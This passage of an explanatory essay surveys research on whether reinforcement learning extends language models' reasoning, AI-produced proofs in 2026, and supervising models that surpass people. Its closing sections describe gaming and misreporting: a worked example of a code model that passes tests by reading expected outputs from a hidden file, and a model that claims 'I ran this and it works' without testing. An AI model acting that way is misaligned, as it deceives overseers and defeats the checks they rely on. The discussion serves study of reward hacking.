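On problems with short numerical answers, a high pass@k may not reflect any reasoning. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a set of probability problems whose answers take only 30 different values. A program that picked one of these values at random would score 3.3% with one attempt and 99.98% with 256. Both scores are higher than the base model's in the table.

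They propose a measure called Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves on at least a fraction τ of its attempts. At a threshold of 2%, the base model in the example covers all the problems and the trained model covers 90%. At any higher threshold, the base model covers none and the trained model still covers 90%. Pass@k turns out to be a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds:

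$$\text{pass@}k = \int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\; \text{Cover@}\tau \; d\tau$$

At k = 1, every threshold has the same weight. At k = 256, thresholds below 2% have 99.4% of the weight, so the result depends almost entirely on whether the model ever succeeds.

Dragoi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with five RL methods and tested it on problems unlike those in its training. Averaged over five kinds of problem, the original model solved 14.9% at least a fifth of the time and 1.1% at least four-fifths of the time. GRPO raised these figures to 22.7% and 12.0%, and the best method to 33.6% and 23.3%. On the probability problems, the original model solved more than the trained models only when a very small share of attempts had to succeed, and this lead was gone once the required share reached 2.5%.

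But guessing does not explain all of the base models' lead. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems, those with a success rate below 5%. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems on GSM8K and for five of the six they could judge on the AIME, though six is a small sample. The curves also crossed in programming, where a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests by chance. Cover@τ shows that RL greatly improves reliability, which Yue and colleagues accept, but it does not show that the trained models gained access to new solutions.

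### How much of an answer does RL change?

Another way to find out what RL adds is to insert parts of a trained model's answers into the base model's. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and tested it on 120 AIME problems. They then had the base model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's first-choice token wherever it differed from the base model's, which was at about 4% of positions.

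| How the answer was written | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained model alone | 10.0% |
| Untrained model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same, using its own first choice wherever the models differed | 14.7% |
| Untrained model, using the trained model's choice wherever they differed | 18.4% |
| Trained model alone | 19.3% |

The inserted tokens recovered 90.5% of the gain from RL. The opening word "Alright" alone recovered 35%. That word contains no mathematics, so that part of the gain must come from eliciting abilities the model already had.

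The rest is harder to classify. These answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so 4% is about 250 choices, enough to redirect a whole solution. The base model did much worse when it used its own most likely choices at the same points. Sharpening its distribution, by sampling in proportion to the fourth power of its probabilities, did not reproduce the gain either. This raised accuracy by 2 to 4 points on the easier MATH-500 but gave no consistent improvement on the AIME. RL had therefore done more than concentrate probability on the answers that were already most likely under the base model.

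The combination of models also retained more variety. With 256 attempts, it solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone. Most of the gain in accuracy was therefore possible without losing as much coverage as the trained model did.

### Is lost coverage the price of accuracy?

Some loss of coverage is unavoidable under certain conditions, according to a theory by Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the kind that checks final answers.) The theory treats a model as choosing from a fixed set of solution strategies, with the same mixture for every problem. If strategy $j$ has an average success rate of $f_j$ and a starting weight of $w_{0,j}$, an amount $t$ of training changes its weight to

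$$w_j \propto w_{0,j}\, e^{t f_j}$$

Suppose nine problems out of ten can be solved only with strategy A, and the tenth only with strategy B. A base model that uses A 60% of the time and B 40% solves 58% of the problems in one attempt and 99.8% in eight. If training raises A's share to 99%, the model solves 89% in one attempt but only 91% in eight, because it now rarely tries B.

Liu proves that when every strategy has some problems that only it can solve, any update that raises average accuracy makes at least one problem less likely to be solved. If the hardest problems can be solved only by strategies with below-average success rates, the base model must overtake the trained one at some number of attempts.

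The theory assumes a fixed set of strategies, so it cannot show whether RL creates abilities. It also assumes that problems share a mixture of strategies. If each problem had its own independent mixture, ideal training would not make any problem harder to solve. A real model reads the problem before choosing a method, so how much of its ability to solve some problems it loses should depend on how well it can tell which method each one needs.

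*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) treats the loss as a correctable fault. If the base model solves a problem 1% of the time, there is a 92% chance that a group of eight attempts will contain no right answer. Updates from easier problems may push the model away from the rare solution before it appears in a group.

The correction is to test each problem on a frozen copy of the base model. If at least one of eight attempts succeeds, training on that problem proceeds as usual. Otherwise, the model receives no reward for the problem, only a penalty for moving away from the base model. Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B three times with each method and tested it on olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH.

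| | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| Ordinary RL | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| RL with the correction | 29.0% | 73.0% |

The correction mainly helped with problems that the base model solved less than 10% of the time but could often solve in 256 attempts. On these, ordinary RL lowered pass@256 by 39 points, while the corrected version left it roughly unchanged. In a single run, stopping ordinary RL after 300 steps instead of 1,000 gave the same single-attempt accuracy and a pass@256 of 70.2%, so some of the damage came from training for too long.

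Although 73.0% is higher than the base model's score, Zhou does not claim that the method finds new kinds of solution. Pass@256 can rise even if training only makes the model produce solutions it already had more often. For example, if training raises the model's success rate on a problem from 0.3% to 3%, pass@256 for that problem rises from 54% to nearly 100%, even though the base model already solved it about once in 330 attempts.

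### Does longer training reach new problems?

Researchers at Nvidia reached the opposite conclusion about training time in 2025. They argued that earlier studies had stopped RL after a few hundred steps, before the models could explore, and they developed ProRL, a method for much longer runs. ProRL adds safeguards to GRPO, including a KL penalty and regular replacement of the reference model, to keep the model's answers from becoming too uniform.

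Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, offer a theory of why longer training might help. They consider how an average training step changes the score from which the model calculates an option's probability. When the options' advantages average to zero, their formula reduces to

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta z_v] = \eta\, \pi(v)\, A(v)$$

where $\pi(v)$ is the option's probability, $A(v)$ is its reward minus the average reward, and $\eta$ sets the step size. A rare option receives a small push even if it is the best one available.

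Suppose a model uses a mediocre method 60% of the time, an excellent one 1% of the time and a useless one 39% of the time, with average rewards of 0.5, 1 and 0, respectively. The overall average reward is 0.31. Training pushes the mediocre method up about 16 times as strongly as the excellent one, and the mediocre method grows so fast that the excellent one's probability falls slightly. Later, the shares might be 97%, 2% and 1%. The average reward is then 0.505, so the mediocre method is below average and training begins to replace it with the excellent one.

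On this account, coverage shrinks in the first stage and can grow in the second. The second stage can start only if the excellent method still appears in some samples and earns a higher reward than the mediocre one.

Experiments by Yao and colleagues support the value of preserving variety. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version of GRPO that learns only from answers with below-average rewards. With 256 attempts, the trained model solved 20 of the 30 problems on the 2025 AIME, while the base model and ordinary GRPO each solved 14. However, they did not compare short runs with long ones.

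In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared ProRL models, question by question, with the model they started from, to see what the longer training had achieved. That starting model had 1.5 billion parameters and had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Most of the tests allowed 1,024 to 8,192 attempts per question, and some puzzles allowed up to 16,384. The table shows the results for the second version of ProRL.

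| | ProRL solved it | ProRL did not |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model solved it | 2,388 | 175 |
| Starting model did not | 48 | 793 |

ProRL lost more than three questions for each one it gained, but the starting model had already solved three-quarters of the questions, so there were far more to lose than to gain. ProRL solved 5.7% of the questions the starting model had failed and failed 6.8% of those it had solved, so the rates of gain and loss were similar. Some individual changes are also due to chance, since a model that very rarely solves a question may get it right in one set of samples and not in the next.

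Of the 48 new questions, 39 were outside mathematics. On three kinds of puzzle, including colouring a graph with 20 vertices, the first version of ProRL stayed ahead of the starting model even at the largest number of attempts tested. These results are the study's best evidence that RL can extend the range of problems a model can solve. On a different graph-colouring task, RL greatly improved reliability but not coverage. ProRL was right on the first attempt 96% of the time, compared with 12% for the starting model, but both solved every problem within 2,048 attempts.

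In some areas, ProRL did better than its base model with one attempt but worse with many. On puzzles about counting animals' legs, it scored 28% to the base model's 4% with one attempt, and 30% to 40% with 1,024. Wu, Xuan and colleagues found a net loss of coverage in all eight trained models they examined, though the loss was very small in the two with 14 billion parameters.

### Help with problems that gave no signal

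More training cannot help with a problem if every attempt fails. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to make such problems usable by adding a small number of demonstrations. Each of their three rounds had three steps:

1. The model attempts every training problem up to 256 times, and the researchers sort the problems by when it first succeeds.
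2. A teacher writes detailed solutions to 20 problems, ten that the model first solved soon after its 32nd attempt and ten just beyond its reach at 256. The model trains on these with SFT.
3. The model then practises with GRPO on problems chosen for its current level.

Across five models and three mathematics tests, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points. Counted across all five models, 538 problems were unsolved after 256 attempts before training. After training with the curriculum, the models solved 226 of these. Since 350 problems were unsolved at the end, the models must also have lost the ability to solve 38 that they could solve before. This is a much better balance of gains and losses than ProRL's.

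The baselines are a reason for caution. Cai and colleagues recorded 0% for Qwen3-8B on a single attempt at the 2024 AIME, but Zhang, Lu and colleagues measured 20% for Qwen3-8B-Base. Scores this low suggest that something other than mathematical ability limited the models, such as a cap on length or the format of the answers, and training may have solved some of the new problems by fixing that. The result also does not show what RL can do alone, because the teacher supplied solutions that the model had not found.

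Human solutions can play the same part. *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReGFT, a method in which the model sees part of a human solution as a hint and then has to write its own solution from the beginning. ReGFT's hints resemble STaR's, but they give steps towards the answer instead of the final answer. In a test of the hints, the researchers showed the model the first 80% of each human solution and left out the end, which usually contains the answer.

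Wu, Li and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B-2507-Instruct on 4,428 olympiad-level problems. With 64 attempts per problem, the model solved 68.6% without hints and 70.8% with them. It solved 5.9% of the problems only with hints and 3.6% only without. They fine-tuned the model on correct solutions to the hard problems, produced both with and without hints, then trained it with RL.

| Fine-tuning before RL | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
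|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.1% | 60.5% | 39.8% |
| The model's own correct solutions | 68.3% | 60.8% | 38.3% |
| The same, plus solutions written with hints | 70.0% | 61.6% | 40.3% |

RL levelled off at a higher accuracy after fine-tuning on the hinted solutions, so human solutions can raise the limit of later training even when the model never copies them. SFT directly on the human solutions gave much weaker results before and after RL.

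The improvements over RL alone are small. On a 30-problem contest, 2.9 points is less than one problem. Increasing the number of answers per problem during RL from 16 to 64, without hints, added 3.7 to 6.2 points. In these experiments RL also raised pass@k over a wide range of k, contrary to the earlier findings. The researchers attribute this to a different starting model and the larger number of answers per problem.

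### When training can create abilities

Whether training creates abilities depends on more than whether the method is RL or SFT. Li and Liu point out that RL with a strong KL penalty stays close to the base model and mostly reweights answers the model can already sample. SFT can create abilities if its demonstrations come from a stronger model or from search, which produced AlphaGo Zero's training targets.

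Experiments with language models show the same pattern. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, and the fine-tuned version scored higher at every number of attempts. Wu, Xuan and colleagues trained the same base model on one dataset with SFT and with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. SFT maintained or increased coverage on all six tests, while DAPO reduced it on four. On Minerva, DAPO scored 40.8% with one attempt and SFT scored 36.0%, but with 256 attempts SFT scored 66.9% and DAPO 55.2%.

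Li and Liu sort the answers a model might need by how it could reach them. The model already gives some of them often, and SFT or RL can make it do so more consistently. Others are rare but appear with enough sampling, and a verifier can select them for training to reinforce. RL may then seem to discover new answers when compared with SFT on ordinary demonstrations. Comparing it with SFT on verifier-selected answers is fairer, since both methods then have the same information.

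Some problems require the model to get through a series of unlikely steps before it receives any reward. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will produce a complete solution about once in 10 billion attempts, so RL that scores only the final answer will almost never have one to reward. If a verifier can check each step and the model keeps the correct ones, it needs about ten tries per step, or 100 in total. The finished solution can then be used to train the model with SFT or RL.

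Ways past such a barrier include search, tools, feedback on intermediate steps and easier related problems. Self-Guided Self-Play used easier related problems to prove theorems that ordinary RL had left unproved. Li and Liu conclude that when a model has no realistic path to an answer, neither SFT nor RL can supply one without new information.

The pretrained model is therefore close to a ceiling for RL that samples whole answers, checks only the result and keeps the model near its starting point. Most of the experiments that found shrinking coverage used roughly this kind of training, on models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Their results are much weaker evidence about systems that combine RL with search, tools or new data.

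## Have language models passed human level, and did they do it without human data?

In 2026, language models proved hundreds of results that no mathematician had been able to prove, so in part of mathematics they have passed human level. An open problem is a good test of the ceiling because a model that solves it cannot have copied the solution from a demonstration. But these models had learned from an enormous amount of human text, and models of the same generation make mistakes on work that people find routine.

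### Proofs nobody had written

In early August, OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. One concerned multicolour Ramsey numbers. If every pair of points in a set is joined by a line in one of $k$ colours, a large enough set must contain a triangle of a single colour. The new proof shows that the number of points needed grows faster than exponentially in $k$. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) wrote that he had not necessarily expected to see this problem solved in his lifetime.

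On October 6, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the share of problems fully solved at 63%, with special cases solved for another 27%. According to *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026), most of the results came from a single prompt to one model. The prompt told the model to resolve the problem even if it was "open". The average solution took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000.

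OpenAI used a different procedure for one of the biggest results, a step towards the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is that all the zeros of the zeta function with real part between 0 and 1 have real part exactly 1/2. These zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Until October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only very close to real part 1, in a region that narrows as the imaginary part grows. In a 199-page paper, OpenAI's model proved that none of these zeros has a real part above 7/8 or, by symmetry, below 1/8.

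Ignoring smaller factors, the number of primes below $x$ can therefore differ from the predicted number by at most $x^{7/8}$. For $x = 10^{16}$, that is $10^{14}$. The full hypothesis reduces the exponent to 1/2 and the possible error to $10^{8}$, a million times smaller.

OpenAI's models also proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, 2026) dates the proof to October 18 and its translation into Lean to the next day. The result implies that the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little room is needed to turn a needle, holds in every dimension. Human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

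On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, written in 17 million lines of Lean, that he had found with the company's model Claude. A day later, the organisations that develop Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified both the statement and the proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They ran several independent checking programs, two of which have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect argument. Defector reports in *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* that the proof soon shrank to 300,000 lines and then to 76,000.

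In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved within six months, by AI or by people with heavy AI assistance. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four.

### Which human level did the models pass?

A correct proof of an open problem exceeds the combined human standard, the best answer anyone has given, because nobody had solved the problem before. This holds only for that problem. A list of open problems excludes everything people have already solved, so a model cannot do worse than people on it, even if people do many other things better.

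OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to get its 372 results, a rate of 9%, or about 6% counting only full solutions. OpenAI had earlier reported 45%. The lower rate is still remarkable for problems that experts had failed to solve, especially since most of them got only one prompt. But OpenAI has not released data on which problems the model failed to solve, as Hindustan Times noted in *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), so outsiders can't tell what the failures have in common.

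In August, Gowers doubted that language models were better than all humans at every aspect of mathematics. He argued that if they were, they would be producing many more results, given how fast they work. Many more results did appear two months later, which weakens his argument but doesn't refute his conclusion, since the model still failed on nine problems out of ten.

Gowers also rejected the idea that models are good only at finding counterexamples. A counterexample is often a single object that a program can search for and test, so a long run of them would have been less surprising. Later counts support him. Only 78 of OpenAI's 372 October results were counterexamples. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

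The claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis was a joint effort by Anthropic mathematician Alpöge and Claude. It builds on Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting that mirrors the whole numbers. Stepanov used a technique from calculus that does not work for the whole numbers themselves. Alpöge replaced it with a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge credits Claude with the crucial steps and admits that he is not yet an expert in that part of the argument. He also said he had guided Claude towards the right approach, as Business Standard reported in *Riemann puzzle*.

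Claude had failed at the same problem before. When asked to prove the hypothesis, it produced a different result about the zeta function as a by-product. Anthropic described this as extending the reach of mathematicians' ideas. The final success therefore shows what a strong mathematician and a model can do together, but not whether either could have succeeded alone.

Alessandro Maria Masullo may have been close to a proof himself. He wrote a 900-page draft without AI and shared it with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The draft still had substantial gaps in November. If someone fills them, that will show that an exceptional person could have proved the hypothesis, though Alpöge and Claude will still have been first.

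Mathematicians also want to know whether the models had new ideas. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating recognised many things in OpenAI's result on the zeta function that people had tried but not put together. His first impression of the Riemann proof, he told Hindustan Times for *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, was that it used completely different ideas. A model trained to imitate many specialists could plausibly combine familiar ideas that no single specialist had combined, much as Abreu's models combined facts from different experts. It would be harder to explain a proof with new ideas this way.

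### Where models still fall short

The research group Epoch AI (2026) tried six recent models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Graded against that standard, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks.

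In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. A model with this bias would be a poor judge in a self-training loop, because it would choose its own weaker answers to learn from.

Epoch compares the models with specialists doing their own jobs, so a model could fall short of this standard and still do better than most people would. Even so, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

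*Humanity's First Exam* (2026), by Kelly and colleagues at Google, sets a much lower bar, with 544 questions that are easy for people. The researchers built them from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when a model had to answer each question and its close variants correctly on every try.

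Small error rates add up quickly under such a rule. If a model has a 97% chance of success on each of five independent attempts, it gets all five right only 86% of the time. Real errors are not independent, since models tend to fail repeatedly on the same questions, but the calculation shows how a model with a nearly perfect score can still be noticeably unreliable.

Neither test used the systems used for the famous proofs. OpenAI's October results came from an unreleased model, and Alpöge worked with internal versions of Claude. The use of different models may therefore explain some of the contrast between brilliant mathematics and mediocre office work.

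### Does ability follow how easily answers can be checked?

The methods that take a model past its demonstrations need a verifier, so models should be strongest where good verifiers exist. Defector's account of the sciences fits this. It describes a run of major results in pure mathematics and theoretical computer science, where deduction settles questions, and mixed results in physics, where experiment has to decide between theories. Defector mentions an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens without producing a realistic quantum theory of gravity. This is weak evidence of a human advantage, because no physicist has produced one either.

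*Humanity's First Exam* fits this pattern less well. Its questions have definite answers that are far easier to check than a proof, yet models still get some of them wrong. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. A verifier can flag a miscount of the objects in a picture, but that feedback is of limited use if the model does not perceive the picture well enough to count them.

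Mathematical proofs can also be hard to check. A program can instantly compare a final number with the known answer, but experts may need months to check a 199-page argument in ordinary mathematical prose. Lean removes most of that work, but only for results that someone has translated into it. Leech and colleagues found complete Lean proofs for 42% of the October results, and Hindustan Times counted 127, or 34%. Across all the papers, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others within days. If most of the untranslated proofs are correct, the model can write sound arguments well beyond those a program has checked. It may still have learned to do so from problems with checkable answers, just as Absolute Zero's models improved at mathematics by practising on code.

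Another explanation is access to information. Everything needed to settle a mathematical question is in its definitions and the existing literature, much of which is in models' training data. An employee at Epoch knows things that aren't written down anywhere, such as what a colleague found unconvincing last month. A model without that information would do worse even if a program could score its work perfectly.

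Whether models have passed human level also depends on how people count successes. A model that proves 9% of the theorems it attempts is impressive in research, where failed attempts use only computing time, but it would score 9% on an exam. Epoch graded average quality and Kelly and colleagues graded consistency, so both measures penalise failures that a list of solved problems leaves out. The difference resembles that between pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if the model succeeds at least once in k attempts, and Cover@τ, which can require it to succeed nearly every time.

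Companies have also put unusual effort into mathematics. OpenAI ran its model on thousands of open problems, and nobody has reported an effort on that scale in a field like event planning. Understanding AI says models might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding, but that their ability might also prove more general.

Good verifiers probably account for a large part of the pattern, since RL has clearly worked best on problems with checkable answers. We can't tell how large a part, because mathematics is not only easy to check but also entirely expressible in text and heavily targeted by AI companies, and all three may have contributed to its success.

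### What the laboratories have disclosed

The ceiling argument applies to a model whose only target is a fixed set of human answers. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published what training data and rewards they used for the models that produced the 2026 proofs, or how those models got their practice problems. Without those details, we can't tell whether the models were trained toward anything beyond such a set.

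OpenAI has mostly described how it used its finished model. It released the prompts for ten of its October results, with a summary of the model's attempts at each problem. These can help mathematicians follow how the model reached a proof, but they aren't enough to tell whether its skill came from pretraining, demonstrations, feedback on answers or problems it made itself.

The proofs are therefore not evidence for any particular method. DeepSeek-R1-Zero showed that RL without demonstrations can greatly improve a pretrained model's mathematics, so a similar approach may have contributed. Larger pretrained models, search over many attempts and better human-written solutions may also have contributed. The proofs also don't show whether RL creates abilities, because nobody outside the companies can test whether the pretrained models would have found the same proofs with enough attempts.

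### AlphaProof, a documented case

Google DeepMind has described an earlier system, AlphaProof, in much more detail. Combined with a separate geometry program, AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) appeared in Nature in November 2025, according to a timeline by Lean FRO, which develops Lean. The paper describes a system that applies the search-and-learn loop of AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, to proofs.

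In Lean, a proof is a series of commands called tactics, each of which changes what remains to be proved. AlphaProof treats this as a single-player game. Its neural network takes the remaining goals as input, proposes tactics and estimates how much work is left. A search explores the most promising sequences, and Lean rejects any invalid step. When the search finds a complete proof, the network trains on it.

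AlphaProof needed far more problems than people had written in Lean, so the researchers trained a language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. The model produced around 80 million formal statements, many of them different translations of the same problem. A translation that changed the original problem's meaning could still be useful, because it gave AlphaProof a precise statement to try to prove or disprove, and Lean could check either attempt.

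For the hardest contest problems, AlphaProof also trained on variants of the target problem, such as special cases and generalisations. Each proof of a variant adapted the network a little more to the target problem.

| Stage | What people supplied | What the system generated |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | About 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text | |
| Fine-tuning | About 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib | |
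| Main RL | About a million problems in ordinary language | About 80 million Lean statements, with proofs and disproofs |
| Olympiad | The contest problems, translated into Lean by hand | Variants of the problems, with proofs |

AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five human contestants solved. Together with the geometry program's solution, the two programs scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. Some solutions took up to three days, while the contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours.

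Human demonstrations gave AlphaProof a starting point but did not set its final target. The Mathlib proofs taught the network what a plausible step looks like, and RL then trained it on proofs it had found itself. The experiment does not show how well AlphaProof would have done without the human proofs, but a network that began with random tactics would very rarely have completed a proof to learn from.

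### Should models learn from people at all?

In their essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, used AlphaProof to argue for a broader change. They point out that AlphaProof began with about 100,000 human proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with Lean.

Silver and Sutton argue that AI developers have used up, or soon will use up, most of the high-quality human data that could improve a strong model. They add that new theorems, technologies and scientific discoveries are by definition missing from that data. They conclude that progress in important fields needs a source of data that improves as the model does, and they propose the model's own experience of acting in the world and seeing what happens.

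Silver and Sutton apply the same reasoning to human feedback. If a person rates a plan before anyone has tried it, training pushes the model towards plans the person already appreciates and away from better ones the person undervalues. They would instead base rewards on consequences. An assistant that helps someone get fitter might learn from heart rate and sleep, and one that teaches a language might learn from exam results. People would still choose the goal and could say whether they were satisfied.

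Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, that aims to build systems that learn without human data. AlphaGo Zero is the best precedent, but it could learn from random moves only because every game of Go has a winner. In programming or mathematics, a system without human data needs a way other than random attempts to find its first successes.

Sutton objects to human data for a deeper reason than its scarcity. In a 2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested that imitation could give a model a good prior, meaning reasonable first beliefs that experience would then correct. Sutton answered that first beliefs have to be about something that can turn out true or false. He argued that a model that only predicts what people will write has no goal, and so no standard of what is right.

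AlphaProof supports Patel's side of this exchange, at least in mathematics. Its network was first trained to predict human text, which gave it no standard of correctness. Lean later supplied one, and what the network had learned from people was a useful starting point for meeting it. In 2026, models pretrained on human text proved results that no human had proved, which also suggests that learning from people does not limit a model to their level.

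Silver and Sutton's claim that human data alone will not be enough is easier to defend. Outside mathematics and programming, however, experience can be slow and expensive to collect. A laboratory that ran one experiment a day would need more than 13,000 years to run as many experiments as AlphaGo Zero played games in three days. Simulations are faster, but a model trained in one also learns its errors, and finding those errors requires real experiments. For such problems, the knowledge people have already collected may remain valuable long after a model has surpassed them at proving theorems.

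## How can people supervise a model that does better than they can?

Training a model to imitate people limits it, but also makes it easier to supervise. People can read its answers, and it tends to make mistakes they have seen before. Anyone who could have written the demonstrations can also compare the model's answers with their own. Rewarding results does not by itself provide these advantages. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for instance, reached correct answers through reasoning that mixed two languages and was hard to read.

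### The case for copying people

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, considers a "copycat" AI system in *Against mimicry*, an essay on the website Arbital. The copycat predicts what its user would do in its situation and then does that. Its main attraction is that it never does anything its user wouldn't do. It will not plan to seize power unless the user would, and people can follow this argument without understanding how the system works inside.

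Christiano also suggests that people could use AI tools to demonstrate tasks they do badly on their own. The next model could then copy what the person and the tools do together. For example, one model might handle a robot's basic movements while a person combines them into a longer task. The next model would still be copying behaviour that a person had chosen, but the demonstrations could get better as the tools improved.

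For a model trained by SFT, "never" becomes "rarely". Let $S$ be the set of answers that people would sometimes give to a prompt. The KL divergence from the data to the model is at least $-\log p_\theta(S)$, so the probability of an answer that no person would give is limited:

$$1 - p_\theta(S) \le 1 - e^{-\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}} \,\|\, p_\theta)}$$

If the divergence is 0.01, the probability that the model does something no human would do is at most about 1%. More training on more data can lower this limit, but a model that makes a million decisions at that divergence could still do such things in about 10,000 of them. The limit also applies only to prompts like those in the data.

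### Where copying breaks down

Christiano nevertheless rejects the copycat, because a machine may be unable to match people exactly even if it is better than they are at many things. In his example, a person stacks blocks in three seconds in 95% of trials and knocks them over in the other 5%. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the person does.

| Robot's behaviour | Trials in which it stacks the blocks | Chance of doing the same as the person |
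|---|---|---|
| Always stacks slowly | 100% | 0% |
| Fails as often as the person | 95% | 0.25% |
| Always fails | 0% | 5% |

The robot's best imitation of the demonstrations is to fail every time, and minimizing the SFT loss leads to the same result. The robot cannot produce the quick stack, so training can lower only the part of the loss that comes from the demonstrated failures. That part is $-0.05 \log f$, where $f$ is how often the robot fails, and it is lowest when $f$ is 1. The user wants a slow, successful stack, which never appears in the demonstrations.

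A language model could have the same problem. Suppose a programmer's demonstrations often end with "I ran this and it works". A model that can't run programs can still copy that sentence, even though it hasn't tested the code.

In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano proposes that the person make their work easier to copy by trying to do the task the way the machine would, while still always completing it. The machine tries to act like the person, and a second AI system guesses which of them produced each result. In the block example, the person would slow down to ten seconds so the robot could match them.

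This resembles the game in SPIN, except that SPIN's demonstrations stay fixed, while the human target here moves towards the machine. The game doesn't reward the machine for its effect on the world, which Christiano thinks makes a carefully engineered catastrophe much less likely. Once the machine is in use, a person would take part only occasionally. On those occasions, the system would pause before acting, the person would choose an action without seeing the machine's choice, and the evaluator would try to tell the two choices apart.

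The method works only for tasks that the person and the machine can both do in ways the evaluator can't distinguish. It fails, for example, if one can only walk and the other can only crawl. The method therefore cannot exceed human performance without a further process that builds on what the machine has learned, and Christiano is unsure how often such a process would work. In *Against mimicry*, he calls maximising a score the sensible fallback and the only approach that researchers really understood at the time.

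### When the score and the aim part

Training a model to maximise a score works only as well as the score measures what developers want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes the true objective, which nobody can observe directly, from the proxy reward, which developers build from human ratings, model ratings or programs. A model is reward hacking when it raises the proxy at the expense of the true objective. Early in training the two usually rise together, because the easiest way to score better is to answer better. With further training, the model may find answers that the proxy overrates.

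The reward-tilted distribution shows how this happens. Suppose a model writes programs and its reward is the share of tests they pass. At the start, 59% of its programs are sound and pass nine tests out of ten, 40% are useless and pass none, and 1% pass every test by finding the expected outputs in a hidden file and printing them. The true value is 0.9 for a sound program and 0 for the others. $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model, so a smaller $\beta$ means stronger pressure to raise the reward.

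| | Sound programs | Programs that cheat | Average reward | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 59% | 1% | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| β = 1 | 77% | 1.4% | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| β = 0.1 | 96% | 4.4% | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| β = 0.05 | 89% | 11% | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| β = 0.02 | 28% | 72% | 0.97 | 0.26 |
| β = 0.01 | 0.3% | 99.7% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The reward rises in every row, while the true value peaks and then collapses. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses this pattern, a rising score with falling independent ratings, as a sign that training has gone too far. It adds that the sign can miss hacking, because a model may cheat from the start or raise its score without doing worse work. A developer who sees only the reward cannot tell the last row from a success. SFT on honest programmers' work would instead have made the cheating rarer, because none of those programmers read the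 file.

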